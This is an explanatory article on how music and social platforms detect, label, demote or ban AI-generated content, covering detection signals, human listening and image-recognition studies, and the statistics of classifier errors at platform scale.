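# How platforms detect and demote AI-generated content that people cannot recognise

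## How a platform identifies AI-generated content and what it can do about it

AI-generated content is music, images, video or text that a generative model makes. A generator is any model or service that produces this content, such as Suno, which turns a short written prompt into a finished song. Music services, video sites, social networks and search engines now receive AI-generated content in bulk. *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* (Music In Africa) reports that the French streaming service Deezer received about 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January 2026, some 39% of its daily deliveries. Its competitor Tidal put the share at 43% over the 90 days before its announcement of 24 November 2026, according to *Tidal Just Went Further Than Spotify Ever Has On AI-Generated Music* (Hawkins, 2026). Both figures come from the companies and count only the tracks they identified as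 AI-generated.

Most people cannot recognise this material by ear or eye, so platforms look for other evidence. Some platforms delete the items they identify. More often they leave them up and demote them (reduce how often people come across them) or demonetise them (withhold royalties or advertising revenue). Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the public rules of 40 large social platforms between April and June 2025. They found that 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content. Eighteen had rules or practices for disclosure and labelling, six limited what such content could earn, and five restricted posting or distribution beyond their ordinary rules. A platform's practice can differ from these stated policies.

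### Five signals

A song can reach a streaming service through a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to many services at once. The uploader gives the distributor the audio file, title, credits and artwork, and the distributor sends them to the service. The service checks them, adds the song to its catalogue and makes it available to search and to the recommender, the software that chooses what each listener hears next. Along this route, the service can collect five kinds of evidence about the song.

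Disclosure is a statement by the uploader, label or distributor that AI played a part. In music, the standards body DDEX, which sets the data formats for deliveries between record companies and services, has updated its delivery message so that a distributor can state roughly how much AI went into a recording. The options are All, Partly or None, according to Sound Credit, which sells software for music credits. Some services allow more detail, such as Spotify, which lets artists mark AI use in single roles like lyrics or vocals. Disclosure takes little work to process, and it can identify which part of a song a machine made, which a single score for the whole file cannot do. But it depends on honesty, and an uploader who expects a penalty has a reason to stay silent. Spotify warns listeners on its help page, *AI Credits*, that a missing credit does not mean a song is free of AI.

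A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that describes how the file was made and edited. The main standard is C2PA, which users see as Content Credentials. A valid record from a known generator is strong evidence that AI generated the content. Platforms can infer very little from a missing record, because many human-made files have none and not every generator attaches one.

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into the sound, image or text itself for a matching detector to find. Watermarks, too, work only if the generator's maker cooperates. Gao and colleagues counted provenance data and watermarks together and found nine platforms that said they look for either, including YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn.

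A classifier is a program that uses only a file's content to score how likely it is to be AI-generated, so it works without anyone's cooperation. It often does this by measuring artefacts, which are traces that a generator leaves because of the way it builds a file and that people cannot see or hear. Five of the 40 platforms described using classifiers, and Pinterest explained that it runs them to catch images that carry no obvious marker. A score is an estimate, so it can be wrong. The distributor MusicHub treats a high score as a risk indicator, not proof, and sends the release to its staff for review.

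Services can examine how uploaders and listeners behave, which may have nothing to do with how a song sounds. In September 2025 Spotify announced a filter for accounts that upload in bulk, post duplicates or release artificially short tracks. Services also look for bots that play a track over and over to collect royalties. This activity starts only once the song is live, so a service that checks files only when they are uploaded will miss it.

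### From score to flag

A platform flags a file when the classifier's score passes a threshold that the platform sets. Suppose 100 files arrive, 40 fully AI-generated and 60 human-made, which is close to the mix Deezer and Tidal report for new deliveries. The results below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Human-made | 3 | 57 | 60 |
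| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all files that are AI-generated, here 40%. Recall is the share of AI-generated files that the classifier catches, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human-made files that it wrongly flags, here 3 of 60, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are AI-generated, here 36 of 39, or 92%.

The last two measures are easy to confuse. A musician who wants to know the risk that her own song will be wrongly flagged needs the false positive rate, while a moderator who wants to know how many flagged songs are mistakes needs precision. An advertised "accuracy" figure is of little use to either of them if the company doesn't say which measure it means.

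A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human-made files but misses more AI-generated ones. If a stricter setting flagged 30 of the AI-generated files and one of the human-made ones, the false positive rate would fall below 2% and recall would drop to 75%.

Precision also depends on the base rate. Wholly AI-generated songs made up 43% of Tidal's recent deliveries but, Hawkins reported, only about 6% of its whole catalogue. Among 1,000 new deliveries, the imaginary classifier would flag 387 AI-generated songs and about 29 human ones, a precision of 93%. Among 1,000 songs from the catalogue, it would flag 54 AI-generated songs and 47 human ones, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. Scanning the catalogue therefore requires a much lower false positive rate than checking new deliveries.

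### The range of responses

The mildest response is to label the song as AI-generated and leave it where it was. A mistaken label can be hard to remove, though. In Gao and colleagues' survey of platforms' published rules, 13 platforms said they label content automatically, but only two of them, Pinterest and Vimeo, described a way to appeal when human-made work is labelled as AI by mistake.

A user filter lets each person decide whether to block AI-generated content. Under Tidal's *AI Policy* as of August 2026, listeners could change their settings so that AI-labelled recordings would not play.

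A service can stop recommending a song to all users but keep it in the catalogue, where anyone can still find and play it by searching. Deezer (2026) excludes tracks it detects as AI-generated from both algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. The writing platform Medium does much the same with fully AI-generated articles. Medium and the review site Yelp prefer demoting content to removing it. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a practical response to unreliable detection, especially of text, because a wrong demotion does less damage than a wrong deletion.

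Demonetisation takes away a song's income but leaves it playable. 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music* reported that Tidal adopted this policy in mid-2026 for music it identifies as wholly AI-generated. The strongest response is to delete a song or refuse it at delivery. Tidal has now moved to this as well, with a ban that starts on 9 December 2026.

The effect of each step depends on who uploaded the song. A hobbyist who wants listeners loses most from exclusion from recommendations, and may never have earned enough to notice demonetisation. Demonetisation hurts a fraudster more, because he wants only the royalties and has little need for recommendations when his own bots play the songs.

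### Where a flag enters the recommender

A large platform holds too many items to evaluate them all for every visitor, so its recommender narrows them down in steps. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes four steps. Moderation comes first and removes items that should not be recommended to anyone. Candidate generation then makes a rough selection for one user, typically about 500 items. Ranking scores each candidate, based mainly on how likely that user is to click, like, share or keep watching. Re-ranking adjusts the order of the list as a whole, for example by spacing out posts from the same account.

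Candidate generation has to be quick. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) notes that this stage can draw on billions of items and usually involves no in-depth analysis. Running an AI-content classifier at this stage, on every file for every visitor, would make little sense. It is more practical to score each file once, when it is uploaded, and store the result for the recommender to look up.

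Platforms exclude a flagged song from recommendations at the moderation stage, so it never enters the pool for any listener. Some platforms make exceptions at the next stage. Spotify leaves artist profiles with an AI-generated identity out of its recommendations by default, but a listener who follows such a profile can still get its music. User filters vary by listener, so they have to be applied after the common pool is formed, and they can take time to work. Tidal warned that recommendations might take a day to refresh and album suggestions a few days, with blocked tracks greyed out in the meantime.

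Down-ranking, a softer form of demotion, happens at the ranking stage. The ranking score is usually a weighted sum, and platforms subtract points for items that look undesirable. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a sample formula from Thorburn and colleagues. Cut down to three of its terms, it reads:

score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(share) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for a probability that the platform's models estimate. A post with a 30% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a share earns 0.8 points. If the models estimate a 2% chance that the post is clickbait, it loses 0.2 points and keeps most of its score. At 50%, it loses 5 points and ranks too low for users to see it.

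A platform could add a term of the same form for the probability that an item is AI-generated. The penalty would then grow smoothly with the classifier's score, so the platform would not need a threshold. This would also spread smaller errors across more items and make them harder to notice. For example, a human musician whose song scored 0.3 would lose some of her audience without receiving a flag that she could appeal.

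The remaining responses do not work through ranking. A label appears when the song is displayed, after the recommender has chosen it. To demonetise a song, the platform changes how it is treated in the royalty accounts. Deletion removes the song from the catalogue and therefore from search.

### Origin, quality and fraud

Arguments about "AI slop" often combine three separate complaints: that a machine made the item, that the item is poor, and that someone is using it to cheat. A platform can act on any one of these without the others. Disclosure, provenance records, watermarks and classifiers are evidence that AI made an item, while account behaviour is mainly evidence of spam and fraud. None of these five signals measures whether a song is good, so platforms judge quality by how audiences behave or by crude signs such as duplication and very short running times.

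Most music services pay rights holders from a common pot in proportion to their streams, so every fake stream takes money from someone else. According to Deezer figures reported by Music In Africa, up to 85% of streams on AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. But AI-generated tracks drew only 1–3% of all streams. If these figures cover the same period, fraudulent plays of AI-generated music made up at most about 2.6% of all streams, which is less than a third of the fraud on the service. In that case, a perfect detector of AI-generated music would have missed more than two-thirds of the fraudulent streams. It would also have flagged AI-generated songs that real people chose to play.

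Deezer removes tracks from algorithmic recommendations because they are AI-generated, but it withholds payment based on whether it judges the streams fraudulent. Spotify's spam filter targets uploaders' behaviour, so it covers someone who uploads thousands of duplicate human recordings but not someone who releases one carefully made synthetic song. Impersonation doesn't depend on spam or poor quality, since a well-made cloned voice can still deceive the singer's fans. Invented artists can also deceive listeners. Spotify's badge for AI-generated identities applies to the face and name on a profile, and the music may be entirely human.

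### Fully AI-generated and AI-assisted work

A fully AI-generated song is produced from a prompt and contains no human performance or recording. An AI-assisted song is the work of a person who used generative tools for part of it. The music platform Subvert's *AI Policy* points out that even standard production tools have contained machine learning for over a decade, and that a "made with AI" tag on a song with automated mastering would mislead listeners.

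Platforms define AI-generated content differently, and only nine of the 40 in Gao and colleagues' survey defined it at all. TikTok's definition covered anything that machine learning had generated or modified, while the Japanese art site Pixiv's covered only works in which AI did all or most of the production. If a singer writes a song, plays the guitar part and uses a generator for the vocals, the song is "Partly" AI in the DDEX format and meets TikTok's definition. Tidal allows it without a label. The music shop Bandcamp bars music made wholly or in substantial part with AI, according to The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here's how other streaming platforms compare* (2026), so whether it allows the song depends on whether the vocals count as a substantial part.

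Tidal said it acted only on wholly AI-generated recordings because of detection errors, and accepted that a song that was 99% AI-generated might go unlabelled. This narrow rule protects most people who use AI as a tool, but a classifier can still mistake their work for fully synthetic music. The table of 100 files has no row for partly AI-generated music. In August 2026 Tidal's appeal route did not cover the artists who make it either, since it invited appeals from artists whose tracks it had wrongly tagged and who had not used AI to create the recording.

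## Tests of whether people can tell AI-generated content from human work

Researchers test whether people can recognise AI-generated content by giving them a mix of AI-generated and human-made items and asking which is which. They compare the results with chance, the score that guessing would produce. In the music and image tests described here, average scores ranged from about chance to 85%. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers chose the items and what they counted as a correct answer.

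### The Deezer/Ipsos listening test

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos ran an online survey for Deezer with 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Each participant heard three tracks, two fully AI-generated and one human-made, and had to say which were AI-generated. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% couldn't tell the difference. All three tracks were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Deezer's announcement did not name the generators used to make the AI tracks.

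Deezer's 97% failure rate depends on a strict pass mark. O'Brien reported in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that participants passed only if they judged all three tracks correctly. Someone who guessed on every track would have a one in eight chance of passing (½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%). If all 9,000 participants had guessed, almost 88% would be expected to fail.

Only 3% passed, which is much worse than coin-tossing. The answer options, which Deezer's announcement did not list, might explain this. If people could also answer "don't know", someone choosing at random among the three options would pass one time in 27, or 3.7%. Alternatively, one track may have misled nearly everyone. If 80% of people judged each of two tracks correctly, only 5% judged the third correctly, and the three answers were independent, about 3% would pass (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05), even though 55% of the individual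 answers would be correct.

O'Brien played Deezer's three tracks to ten people. One of them passed, and 43% of all answers were correct, but the sample is too small to distinguish that from chance. Several people told him that one song was so obviously AI-generated that they suspected a trap and answered that it was real, so listeners can notice the signs of AI and still answer incorrectly.

The Deezer test shows that very few people could tell which of these three songs were AI-generated. Three songs from one genre are too small a sample to show how often people misidentify AI-generated music in general.

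In the survey's second edition, in November 2026, 74% of 6,672 music streaming users told Ipsos they thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Deezer compared this with its own records of more than 53,000 people who joined in October, nearly 57% of whom already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists.

The 74% and 57% come from different groups, so they don't establish a minimum share of people who were wrong about their own playlists. If the groups had been the same, that minimum would be 31%, because the two figures add up to 131%. People who switch services may also have larger or more varied collections than the average user. The 57% also depends on Deezer's detector, and one false positive is enough to add a person to the count. For someone with 500 human-made songs, the chance of at least one wrong flag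 would be 39% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 5% at a rate of 0.01%.

### Music

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test in *Echoes of Humanity*, with 308 listeners in June and July 2025. Each listener heard four pairs of songs, each with one AI-generated song and one human-made song. Reddit users had made the AI-generated songs with Suno and posted them between July 2023 and February 2025, so the researchers had no control over the prompts. The human-made songs came from a 2019 collection of independent artists' work, which is older than Suno.

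The researchers matched two of the four pairs at random. For the other two, they chose songs of the same genre that a computer model rated as very similar. Listeners could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI-generated, or that they couldn't tell. They named a single song in 57% of their answers, and the main scores count only those answers, so guessing would score 50%. On random pairs, listeners were right 53% of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. On similar pairs, they were right 66% of the time, or 75% when the songs had lyrics. Across all answers, 34% were correct.

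Similar songs are easier to tell apart, probably because the remaining differences, such as the quality of the voice, stand out more. People who stream music rarely hear a matching human song for comparison, and nobody has told them to listen for AI. The random pairs are therefore probably a better guide to everyday listening, but even those results may overstate how well the public can identify AI music. Figueiredo and colleagues kept only participants who recognised Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a check question, so the group may have known more about music than most people do.

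The songs also came from generators available by early 2025. *Melody or Machine* (2025), a paper on music classifiers, reports a comparison of songs from different sources in which people heard two at a time and chose the one that sounded more realistic. It gives the results as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Songs the researchers made with the generator Udio scored 1093, while Udio songs from an earlier test collection scored 887. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means listeners would pick the higher-rated song about 77% of the time. The researchers' songs from Udio and another generator, Riffusion, also rated above the human-made songs. The comparison tested realism, not detection, but it suggests that results from older songs can overstate how well people would detect newer ones.

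### Images

Four recent tests asked people to judge whether still images were real or AI-generated, so random guessing would score 50%. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed a public quiz run by Microsoft. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) describes an online test that had more than 50,000 participants, according to Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult images. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, used portraits from two generators that were current in July 2025.

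| Test | People | Generators | Images | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | 12,500 | DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion and others | People, landscapes and other subjects, 15 per game | 62% |
| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | Over 50,000 | Diffusion models, the most common type of image generator | Portraits, groups and full-body images, as many as each person wanted | 76% of AI-generated images, 74% of real photographs |
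| Pavão | 165 | Midjourney | 20 per session from 120 difficult cases | 54% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | 20 portraits per person, half of them real | 85% |

The choice of images explains much of the difference between 54% and 85%. In the test with more than 50,000 people, accuracy on individual AI-generated images ranged from 32% to 99%, so researchers can change the average substantially by picking hard or easy ones. An uploader who wants to deceive people can lower accuracy by generating many images and posting only the most convincing. Pavão's result is probably closer to that situation, while Roca and colleagues tried to use images typical of those people come across.

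The players' score of 62% was lower than the roughly 67% they would have got by answering "AI" every time, because about two-thirds of the images they saw were AI-generated.

Images from older generators can be harder to spot than those from newer ones. In the Microsoft quiz, players were wrong more than half the time about faces made by generative adversarial networks, a type of generator that dates from 2014. They did better on images from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Roca and colleagues suggest that the faces from the older generators resemble amateur snapshots, whereas the newer generators had a polished, studio-like style that the public had learned to recognise. Players also did badly when AI had replaced only one part of a real photograph.

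The three images that fooled the most players were all real. Only 12.6% of players correctly judged a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, in which the light and colours looked unnatural. People who judge images by style in this way will also accuse photographers whose work looks AI-generated, which is a problem for any platform that relies on users' reports.

### Voices, video and text

The evidence on other media is older. Kim and Kim cite a 2021 experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which people could not reliably detect deepfakes, videos in which software has altered or replaced a person's face. Neither warnings nor payment for correct answers improved their results. Roca and colleagues report accuracy close to 60% in that experiment and in a 2023 test by Somoray and Miller. In a 2022 experiment by Groh and colleagues, people identified real videos more accurately than deepfakes and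 tended to answer "real".

A 2024 study by Frank and colleagues tested people in several countries on images, audio and text. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, describes participants' performance as often at or below chance. These tests all predate the current video and voice generators, and people have had more practice since, so the old scores are a poor estimate of how they would do now.

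### Who does better, and which cues help

Practical experience with music helps. In Figueiredo and colleagues' statistical model, listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a correct answer compared with those who had played for less than a year. Listeners who already knew AI music services had about 2.4 times the odds of those who did not. Formal music education gave no such advantage, and older listeners did worse.

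Musical training helps less when a test removes the voice and the production. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) gave 71 musically trained listeners 18 short melodies and asked whether each was by a human, an AI or both together. Listeners were close to chance (one in three) on the AI-generated and collaborative melodies, and they recognised only 45% of the human ones. The generator was a small custom model trained on 16 of one composer's vocal works, so the result is weak evidence about Suno, but it suggests that trained listeners get little help from the melody itself.

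The comments that Figueiredo and colleagues collected are consistent with this. Listeners often cited the singing or the lyrics to explain their choices, saying, for example, that a voice was robotic or that the words made no sense. Comments about vocals, sound and technical quality were more common with correct answers than with incorrect ones. The researchers did not find this for comments about lyrics, though these were also frequent.

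Accuracy on portraits varied widely with age. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) later analysed Kim and Kim's data in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, and found average accuracy of 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for those in their sixties. People on computers scored almost four percentage points higher than people on phones. Among phone users, those who came across AI more often or were more confident in their ability to detect it did somewhat better. These are correlations, so they don't prove that exposure to AI teaches people to recognise it.

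Skin and surface texture was the most useful cue. Phone users who said they relied on it scored four points higher, after Kim and Kim adjusted for age, sex and other strategies. Relying on a painting-like appearance or on intuition added about two points each. Groh told Kellogg Insight that people scrolling through a feed may miss fakes that they would catch if they studied the image. Tests in which people judge images carefully may therefore overstate what they notice in normal use.

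### Why machines can succeed where people fail

Roca and colleagues point out that developers commonly tune image generators with human ratings of quality and appearance. This makes the output more convincing to people, but gives developers no reason to remove the imperceptible artefacts that classifiers measure. So although listeners do no better than guessing, a classifier may do better.

In *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026), all five classifiers had F1 scores above 98% on songs from Suno v3.5. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. The researchers had trained the classifiers on that version of Suno and used clean recordings, which is close to the easiest case for a machine. Roca and colleagues reported that Microsoft's own image detector was right more than 95% of the time, while people who took Microsoft's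 quiz were right 62% of the time.

Kim, Kim and colleagues gave 19 general-purpose AI models the same portraits that people had judged. Accuracy ranged from 58.3% for Meta's llama-4-maverick to 92.8% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, which did better than people in their twenties. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 identified all 132 AI-generated portraits but misclassified 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated, so its average accuracy was 88.6%.

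That average hides how well claude-fable-5 could separate the two groups. Psychologists measure this ability with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between an observer's typical impression of real and AI-generated items, in standard deviations. It does not depend on which answer the observer prefers. On the usual assumption that impressions follow a normal distribution with the same spread for both groups, an observer with no preference would be correct with probability:

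accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Young adults had a d′ of about 2.4, which gives an accuracy of 88.5%, almost exactly their actual score. For claude-fable-5, d′ was 3.41, which would give about 96% if the model did not lean towards answering "AI". A platform cannot easily correct such a lean in its users, but it can correct one in a classifier by moving the threshold, provided the classifier returns a reliable score.

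## What statistical theory says about detection errors at platform scale

A classifier that outperforms listeners still makes mistakes, and a streaming service checks so many tracks that even a low error rate produces many of them. The number of mistakes depends on the classifier's recall, its false positive rate and the share of incoming tracks that are AI-generated. Bayes' rule combines these three quantities to give the precision of a flag, which is the probability that a flagged track is AI-generated.

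### Precision from Bayes' rule

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Correct flags make up a share b × r of all tracks, and mistaken flags on human music make up a share (1 − b) × f, so

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the chance that a track is AI-generated divided by the chance that it is human-made. A flag multiplies the odds by r / f, which is 90 when recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 1%. If AI-generated and human-made tracks are equally common, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 90:1. If only one track in 100 is AI-generated, it raises them from 1:99 to 90:99, so the flagged track is still slightly more likely to be human-made.

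### One day of deliveries at Tidal

Tidal estimates that it will turn away 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day under its ban (Boles, 2026, *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*). If these are 43% of deliveries, Tidal receives 186,000 to 198,000 tracks a day, of which about 110,000 are human-made.

Tidal uses a detector from the French company Ircam Amplify, whose chief executive has said its false positive rate is below 0.02%. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's detector independently. The paper's precision figure and track counts imply a false positive rate of 2.3%, although its results table lists 9.0%. The table below applies the company's figure, the implied 2.3% and a round 1% to Tidal's 110,000 human tracks.

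| False positive rate | Human tracks wrongly flagged per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 1,100 | 400,000 |
| 2.3% | 2,530 | 920,000 |

Tidal's catalogue provides a rough check on these rates. According to Boles, about 27 million tracks, or 6.3% of the catalogue, carry the AI tag. A detector that flagged 9% of human tracks, and at least as large a share of AI-generated ones, would have tagged at least 9% of the catalogue. If Tidal has scanned everything, the printed 9.0% therefore cannot be its system's rate. A rate of 2.3% is still possible, but it would mean that about a third of the 27 million tags were on human music. A rate of 0.02% would mean that about 80,000 were.

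The 43% is also a detector's output, so it includes false positives and leaves out the AI-generated tracks that the detector missed. Rearranging the terms of Bayes' rule gives an estimate of the true base rate:

b = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Liu and colleagues measured a recall of 71.1% across ten generators. At that recall and a false positive rate of 2.3%, the true AI share of deliveries would be 59%, leaving about 78,000 human tracks a day instead of 110,000. But the detector caught every Suno track in their test, and Tidal attributes 94% of its tagged tracks to Suno. At 100% recall, the AI share would be 42%. The 94% covers only tracks the detector caught, so it doesn't measure how much music from other generators got through.

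### What changes as the AI share rises

The next table shows 100,000 deliveries at four base rates, with recall fixed at 90%.

| Base rate | AI-generated tracks missed | Precision at a 0.02% false positive rate | Precision at 1% | Precision at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 97.8% | 47.6% | 28.3% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 99.8% | 90.9% | 81.3% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 99.98% | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 99.998% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

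Precision improves from row to row although the classifier stays the same. A platform that reports rising precision may therefore only be receiving more AI-generated music. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that more than 60% of Tidal's deliveries on 6 November were AI-generated. If 110,000 human tracks arrived that day as usual, precision at a false positive rate of 1% would have been 99.3%, up from 98.5% on an average day. The classifier would still have wrongly flagged 1,100 human tracks, and the number of AI-generated tracks it missed would have doubled from about 8,300 to 16,500.

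Unflagged tracks also become less trustworthy as the base rate rises. With a false positive rate of 1%, about one unflagged track in 1,000 is AI-generated when the base rate is 1%. When the base rate is 90%, 9,000 of the 18,900 unflagged tracks are, so a listener who filters out all labelled tracks would still get a catalogue that is nearly half AI-generated.

### Why deletion needs a lower error rate than labelling

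Whether a given precision is good enough depends on what the platform does with the flag. Acting on a flag does more good than harm when precision exceeds

harm of a wrong action / (harm of a wrong action + benefit of a right one)

If a wrong label does as much harm as a correct label does good, labelling does more good than harm when precision exceeds 50%, and a false positive rate of 1% is easily low enough for Tidal's new deliveries. But if wrongly deleting a musician's song does 999 times as much harm as correctly deleting an AI-generated one does good, precision must exceed 99.9%. With a recall of 90%, this requires a false positive rate below about 0.07% for new deliveries and 0.006% for the existing catalogue, where AI-generated tracks are rarer.

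The ratio of 999 is invented, but there are reasons to think the real one is high. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) warns that false positives can cause musicians irreparable financial and reputational harm. Deleting a typical AI-generated track brings little benefit, since Boles reports that 96% of Tidal's tagged tracks had no streams in the previous three months.

The same paper recommends that people make the final decision, with the score as one piece of evidence. Reviewing every flag would be expensive. At a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90%, Tidal's classifier would produce about 75,000 flags a day, which would take about 470 full-time reviewers at three minutes per flag. Reviewers can't reliably identify AI-generated music by ear, so they would also need other evidence, such as the musician's project files. Labelling tracks automatically and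 reserving human review for deletions would be cheaper.

Very low error rates are also hard to verify. If a detector makes no mistakes on n human tracks, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.02% therefore takes about 15,000 human tracks without a mistake. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* set its thresholds so that none of 5,000 human tracks triggered a flag. The true rate could still be as high as 0.06%, which at Tidal's volume would be 66 human tracks a day.

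### A limit on any detector

Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error, but only up to a point. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit from the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine output. For any set of possible outputs, there is a probability that the generator produces something in the set and a probability that a person does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if both sources produce every output equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same output.

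Every detector picks out one such set, namely the items it flags. The generator's output falls into the set with probability r and human output with probability f, so

r − f ≤ TV

Catching 90% of AI-generated items at a false positive rate of 1% therefore requires a TV of at least 0.89. If TV were 0.1, no detector with that false positive rate could catch more than 11% of them.

Sadasivan and colleagues state the limit in terms of AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI-generated item a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Their bound is

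AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV² / 2

This allows at most 0.875 at a TV of 0.5, 0.68 at 0.2 and 0.595 at 0.1.

The theorem holds for music and images as well as text, but it doesn't specify how large TV is. The paper's pessimistic conclusion depends on a separate assumption, that TV shrinks as generators improve. The researchers tested this assumption on short artificial sequences and on four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found smaller distances for larger models. To make the GPT-2 estimates feasible, they divided the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the order in which the groups appeared. This hides all differences within a group, so the true distances are probably larger.

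Listeners' failure to recognise AI-generated songs is weak evidence that TV is small, because TV also depends on inaudible artefacts. If every song from a generator contained a trace that human recordings never have, TV would be 1, however convincing the songs sounded. A watermark deliberately adds such a trace, and Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking can raise their bound close to 1.

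### From a single track to a whole account

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a platform often has many items from the same source, such as all the posts of one Twitter account. A difference too small to settle the origin of one post can settle the origin of the whole collection. If the items are independent, the TV between human and machine collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows. In their formula, the number of items needed grows in proportion to

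(1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − AUROC))

where TV is the distance for a single item and AUROC is the target. Halving the distance quadruples the number of items needed.

Suppose a test flags 20% of AI-generated tracks and 10% of human ones, the best possible result at that false positive rate if TV is 0.1. This test is nearly useless for judging a single track. But if an account has 100 tracks, all from the same source, the platform could choose to flag the account only when the test flags at least 16 of them. That rule would flag 87% of fully AI-generated accounts and 4% of human ones. With 500 tracks and a cut-off of 75, it would flag more than 99% of fully AI-generated accounts and fewer than one in 1,000 human ones.

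Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. When they gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. If the scores were normally distributed and the passages were independent, the second passage would have raised it to only about 81%, so something else in the set-up may have helped.

A classifier can also take several samples from a single track. Liu and colleagues found that longer excerpts generally improved detection. But the parts of a song share a singer, a recording and a mix, so each new excerpt adds less information than an independent song would.

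Detection errors can also be correlated across the songs on one account, because a production style that confuses the detector on one song may confuse it on every song the musician releases. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent samples and found that detection requires more samples when the dependence is stronger. By a standard formula for equally correlated samples, 100 songs with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as nine independent songs, and no number of songs with that correlation can provide more than ten independent songs would.

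Account-level detection also assumes that every track on an account has the same origin. If a musician uploads both her own recordings and fully AI-generated songs, a verdict on the whole account will be wrong for some tracks. A spammer can avoid the method by opening a new account for every few tracks, which leaves the platform with little more than the evidence from single tracks.

### Why one test per generator inflates false alarms

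Testing more tracks from an account helps only if the platform combines the results properly. If it penalised an account for a single flagged track, human accounts with more tracks would be more likely to be penalised by mistake. With a false positive rate of 1% per track and independent errors, 63% of human accounts with 100 tracks would have at least one flag.

The same problem arises when a detector runs a separate test for each generator. Du, Li and He (2026), in *IncrementDET*, built a detector of this kind, which flags a track if any of its tests does. If k independent tests each have a false positive rate of a, the overall rate is

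1 − (1 − a)^k

If twelve independent tests each wrongly flagged 5% of human-made tracks, 46% of those tracks would be flagged by at least one test. Du and colleagues measured a rate of 33.6% on human music from the sources they had used to set the thresholds. The measured rate was lower because the tests tend to wrongly flag the same tracks. On human music from new sources, the rate reached 41.0%.

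The Šidák correction solves the formula for a, so that the overall rate stays at a chosen target:

a = 1 − (1 − target)^(1/k)

To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% across twelve tests, each test may wrongly flag only about 0.43% of human tracks. With this correction, the measured overall rate was between 3.2% and 4.3% on familiar sources. On new sources it was between 5.5% and 7.9%, because the correction can't compensate for human music that differs from the tracks used to set the thresholds. Du and colleagues therefore advise platforms to set thresholds on music from their own catalogues.

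The correction also reduced recall. The average across the twelve generators fell only from 99.8% to 97.2%, but recall on Suno fell from 99.5% to 82.5%. At Tidal, where Suno accounts for most of the tagged tracks, a similar loss would lower overall recall far more than it lowered the twelve-generator average.

Each new generator adds another test, so every threshold must be stricter to keep the overall false-positive rate the same. For an overall rate of 0.02% with twelve tests, each test could wrongly flag only about one human track in 60,000. A platform would need several times 60,000 verified human tracks to set such a threshold reliably.

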